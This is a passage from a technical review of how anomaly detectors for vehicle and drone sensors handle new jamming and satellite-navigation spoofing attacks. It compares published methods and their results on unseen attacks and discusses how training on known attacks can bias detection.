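Averaged over all 15 scenarios, the system missed about 0.3% of windows. A new attack that resembles a known one is a minor problem, because the operator still gets an alarm even if it names the wrong attack. The serious failure is an attack that looks normal, as some windows of burst jamming did because the jammer was quiet part of the time.

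The system depended mostly on the generative model. With only the other two scores, it recognized just 57.8% of the new attacks. Bouferroum and colleagues compared 66 weightings of the three scores on the withheld attacks, but the best 15 differed by less than one percentage point, so choosing equal weights can't have inflated the result much.

I expect little of this performance to carry over to most vehicle sensors. A jammer has to add energy to the radio channel, so the attack always leaves a trace in what the detector measures, whereas a spoofer who slowly shifts a satellite-navigation position can keep every reading within its normal range. The withheld attacks were also new settings of one transmitter in one 4 by 5 metre room. The detector therefore had to recognise new timings and waveforms, which is easier than going from jamming to a false gyroscope reading.

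Movement is another obstacle. The first step flagged 8.6% of normal windows, mostly because something was moving near the sensors, and the later steps had to remove these false alarms. A vehicle's radio surroundings change constantly. Each window also contains 32 packets at about four per second, so it takes eight seconds to fill, which is far too long to wait if a drone's gyroscope is under attack. The closest match on a vehicle is probably jamming of its satellite receiver, but the builder would still need normal data from many routes.

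### Training on real and artificial outliers

A detector can use known attacks as examples of abnormal readings without learning to tell one attack from another. Let $p(x)$ be the density of normal readings and $h(x)$ the density of known attacks. A classifier trained to separate normal readings from attacks ranks them by $h(x)/p(x)$. A reading that is rare in normal operation but never occurs in a known attack has a ratio of zero, so it gets the lowest possible attack score. If a reading occurs in neither set, the data do not determine its score, which then depends on how the classifier extrapolates.

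*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* proposes a remedy.

 This 2025 paper adds artificial outliers to the known attacks before training the classifier. If $u(x)$ is the density of the artificial outliers and $\lambda$ is the share of known attacks in the mixture, the classifier ranks readings by

$$\frac{\lambda h(x) + (1-\lambda)\,u(x)}{p(x)}$$

A reading with $p = 0.001$, $h = 0$ and $u = 0.1$ scores 0 without artificial outliers and 50 with an equal mixture. The paper reports that the mixture can improve detection of both known and unknown anomalies. The benefit depends on artificial outliers appearing near the new attack, which evenly scattered ones rarely do when there are many measurements.

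The choice of outliers can greatly affect detection. *RODEO* (2025) compared several sources of outliers for training image detectors. On handwritten digits, the detection score was 60.1 out of 100 with random noise, 90.0 with a fixed collection of photographs, and 99.4 with outliers generated to suit the data. On head scans, photographs scored only slightly higher than noise (61.8 against 59.0), while generated outliers reached 87.3. Builders of image detectors can start from huge public collections of photographs, but there is no similar collection of abnormal gyroscope readings, so a drone builder would have to generate outliers.

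*A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (2025) describes DRA, a design that scores known and unknown anomalies with separate parts of the network. It creates stand-ins for unknown defects by pasting image fragments.

Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, use known attacks only to sharpen the model of normal data. Their network, CLAD, maps each record of network traffic to a point on a sphere. For each normal record $i$, training minimizes

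$$\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j \in P_i} d_{ij}^2 + \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{k \in N} (1-d_{ik})^2$$

where $P_i$ is the set of other normal records in the training batch, $N$ is the set of attacks, and the distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1. This gathers normal records together and pushes attacks towards the opposite side. The anomaly score depends only on the distance from the centre of the normal records, so a new attack does not have to land near the old ones to raise an alarm.

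The training data included 11 types of attack and left out two: Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw that leaks a server's memory, and SQL injection, which sends database commands through a website. The table shows the AUC for some of the methods compared.

| Method | Training data | Heartbleed | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | Normal and known attacks | 0.07 | 0.996 |
| One-class SVM | Normal | 0.99 | 0.75 |
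| Autoencoder with compact codes | Normal | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CLAD | Normal and known attacks | 0.996 | 0.998 |

The training data included two other attacks on websites, which probably explains why the ordinary network recognized SQL injection. On Heartbleed it did far worse than guessing, because it scored almost all normal traffic as more suspicious than the attack. If only SQL injection had been withheld, the ordinary network would have seemed to handle new attacks very well. CLAD did well on both, but the test withheld only two attack types, and the smallest attack class in the dataset has only 11 examples. Wilkie and colleagues also did not set a threshold, so the test does not show what false-alarm rate an operator would get.

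### A familiar attack in a new place

A detector trained on attacks can fail even when the attack stays the same. In *GPS-IDS*, Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues (2024) spoofed the satellite receiver of a one-tenth-scale robotic truck with real radio signals. Their detector consists of classifiers trained on labelled normal and attacked data, although they call it anomaly-based. It uses 14 measurements chosen using a physical model of the truck, such as steering angle, rotation rate and distance from the planned path.

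They collected three sets of data. Set 1 comes from open areas of a university campus and includes spoofing on straight stretches, in turns and at a standstill. Set 2 comes from a park with more trees and has no spoofing in turns. Set 3 is a single session with only 636 rows. The table shows detection rates for two of the seven classifiers.

| Training set | Test set | Support vector classifier | Neural network |
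|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 5.8% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 1 | 6.1% | 69.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 22.8% | 100% |

Training on the varied data (Set 1) and testing on the park data (Set 2) worked well, but the reverse worked badly. The lack of turns in Set 2 may be part of the reason, though Set 2 is also much smaller. When trained on Set 2, the support vector classifier caught only 6% of the attacked rows in Set 1, but its accuracy was still 76% because three quarters of the rows are normal.

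A classifier can also fail by raising false alarms. AdaBoost, the third classifier trained on Set 1, caught every attacked row in the park but also flagged almost every normal row there. The spoofing was obvious. In one run the truck's apparent speed reached 80 metres per second, when it normally drove at no more than 2.5, so a simple speed threshold would have revealed the start of that attack.

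These experiments test detectors in new places and driving situations, not on new types of attack. Papers do not always make this clear. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), for example, uses "unseen" to describe drives in a region absent from the training data. Such tests help measure false alarms, but they cannot show whether a detector would catch a new type of attack.

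### Learning a new attack from a few examples

Meta-learning trains a model to be easy to adjust. Marata, Sankari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, applied it to satellite signals. Their model reads the raw signal's pattern of frequencies over time, along with measurements from the receiver's tracking circuits. Each training task has two sets of labelled examples, a *support set* for adjusting the model and a *query set* for testing the adjusted model. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L$ for its error, the adjustment is

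$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta;\ \text{support set})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Training then looks for the starting point $\theta$ that gives the lowest total error on the query sets after adjustment. When a new kind of spoofing appears, the builder supplies a small labelled support set and adjusts the model in the same way.

The model was originally trained on simpler spoofing attacks. After adjustment, it was more than 99% accurate on every spoofing recording tested, including a sophisticated attack. With five labelled examples per class, its training error was below 0.1, compared with more than 0.6 for an ordinary neural network. Marata and colleagues cite earlier detectors that, on recordings not used for training, were 62% to 78% accurate in one study and 52% to 99.9% accurate in another.

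That comparison unfairly favors meta-learning if the earlier detectors received no examples of the new attack. Someone must notice the attack and label part of it before the method can learn to detect it, so the method cannot catch an unseen attack the first time. It could still help a fleet whose operator labels an incident on one drone and updates the rest.

The recordings also make the task easier than it would be in use. The researchers cut 60 seconds of each recording into 15,000 segments of 4 milliseconds. If the support and query sets come from the same recording, they share the same receiver, location and transmitter. The scenario is also stationary. A better test would adjust the model on one incident and test it on another, with a moving vehicle and a different transmitter. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 2.5 false alarms per second if the detector judged every segment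 separately.

### When known attacks make detection worse

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured what one known type of anomaly does to the detection of others. They trained one detector on normal data and a second on normal data plus the known anomalies, and gave both the same target false-alarm rate. The effect on any type of anomaly is the difference in detection rates:

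$$\xi = D_{\text{with known anomalies}} - D_{\text{normal data only}}$$

A negative $\xi$ means the extra training data made detection worse. The main comparison was between Deep SVDD, trained only on normal data, and Deep SAD, a version of Deep SVDD that also learns from known anomalies.

One experiment used recordings of cellular radio frequencies being misused. The dataset labels each type of misuse NB or WB, apparently for narrowband and wideband. Training on one NB type, which resembled normal use, raised the detection rate for that type and another NB type from almost zero to more than 93%. The same training reduced detection of two WB types by more than 50%. Training on a WB type, which looked quite different from normal use, barely changed the detection of other types.

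Images of clothing gave similar results. With tops as the normal class, training on shirts as the known anomaly improved the detection of pullovers but made boots no easier to detect, and sometimes harder. Training on sneakers raised detection of sandals, boots and bags to at least 80% and did little harm to the detection of other types. Combining shirts and sneakers helped with most types but still made trousers harder to detect, so training on more varied anomalies can still worsen the detection of some others.

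Ye and colleagues suggest that training on anomalies close to normal data changes the anomaly score more than training on distant ones. A network trained to accept tops and reject shirts has to rely on the few features that distinguish them, and it may then ignore features that would reveal a boot. For vehicles, known examples would help most with attacks that a novelty detector struggles to catch, such as a slow position drift, but these are also close enough to normal data to distort the score. Adding a 100-kilometre jump to the training data is probably safer, but the detector should catch such a jump without training on it.

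In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, a benchmark covering 36 algorithms and 61 datasets, Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a different problem with obvious anomalies. In one set of tests, the known anomalies were far from normal data and the unknown ones were close to it. Methods designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies did best when the test contained only known types, but their performance fell sharply as the share of unknown types grew. On one dataset, the DevNet method gave high scores to known anomalies and almost zero to unknown ones.

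This is consistent with the result on sneakers because the two studies make different comparisons. Ye and colleagues compared a detector trained with known anomalies to its normal-only version, while Yao and colleagues compared performance on known and unknown types. Training on obvious attacks can leave a detector no worse at catching subtle ones, but its test score can still greatly overstate its ability to catch them.

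The benchmark doesn't favour training on normal data alone either. Methods that model normal patterns by reconstruction stayed stable as unknown types increased, but they generally performed poorly. General-purpose classifiers performed better, especially *tabular foundation models*, which train in advance on many tables of data and then take the labelled examples as input. They remained competitive even when unknown anomalies made up most of the test. Most of the datasets have nothing to do with vehicles, so for a drone builder these results are a reason to try such a classifier alongside a novelty detector, not in place of one.

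A builder with recordings of several attacks can estimate the effect by leaving one type out of training at a time and calculating $\xi$ for it. If $\xi$ is negative for a false gyroscope reading after training on GPS attacks, the GPS attacks belong in a separate classifier, where they cannot distort the novelty detector's score. That classifier gets its own share of the false-alarm rate. The estimate needs many separate attacks, not just many readings from a few.
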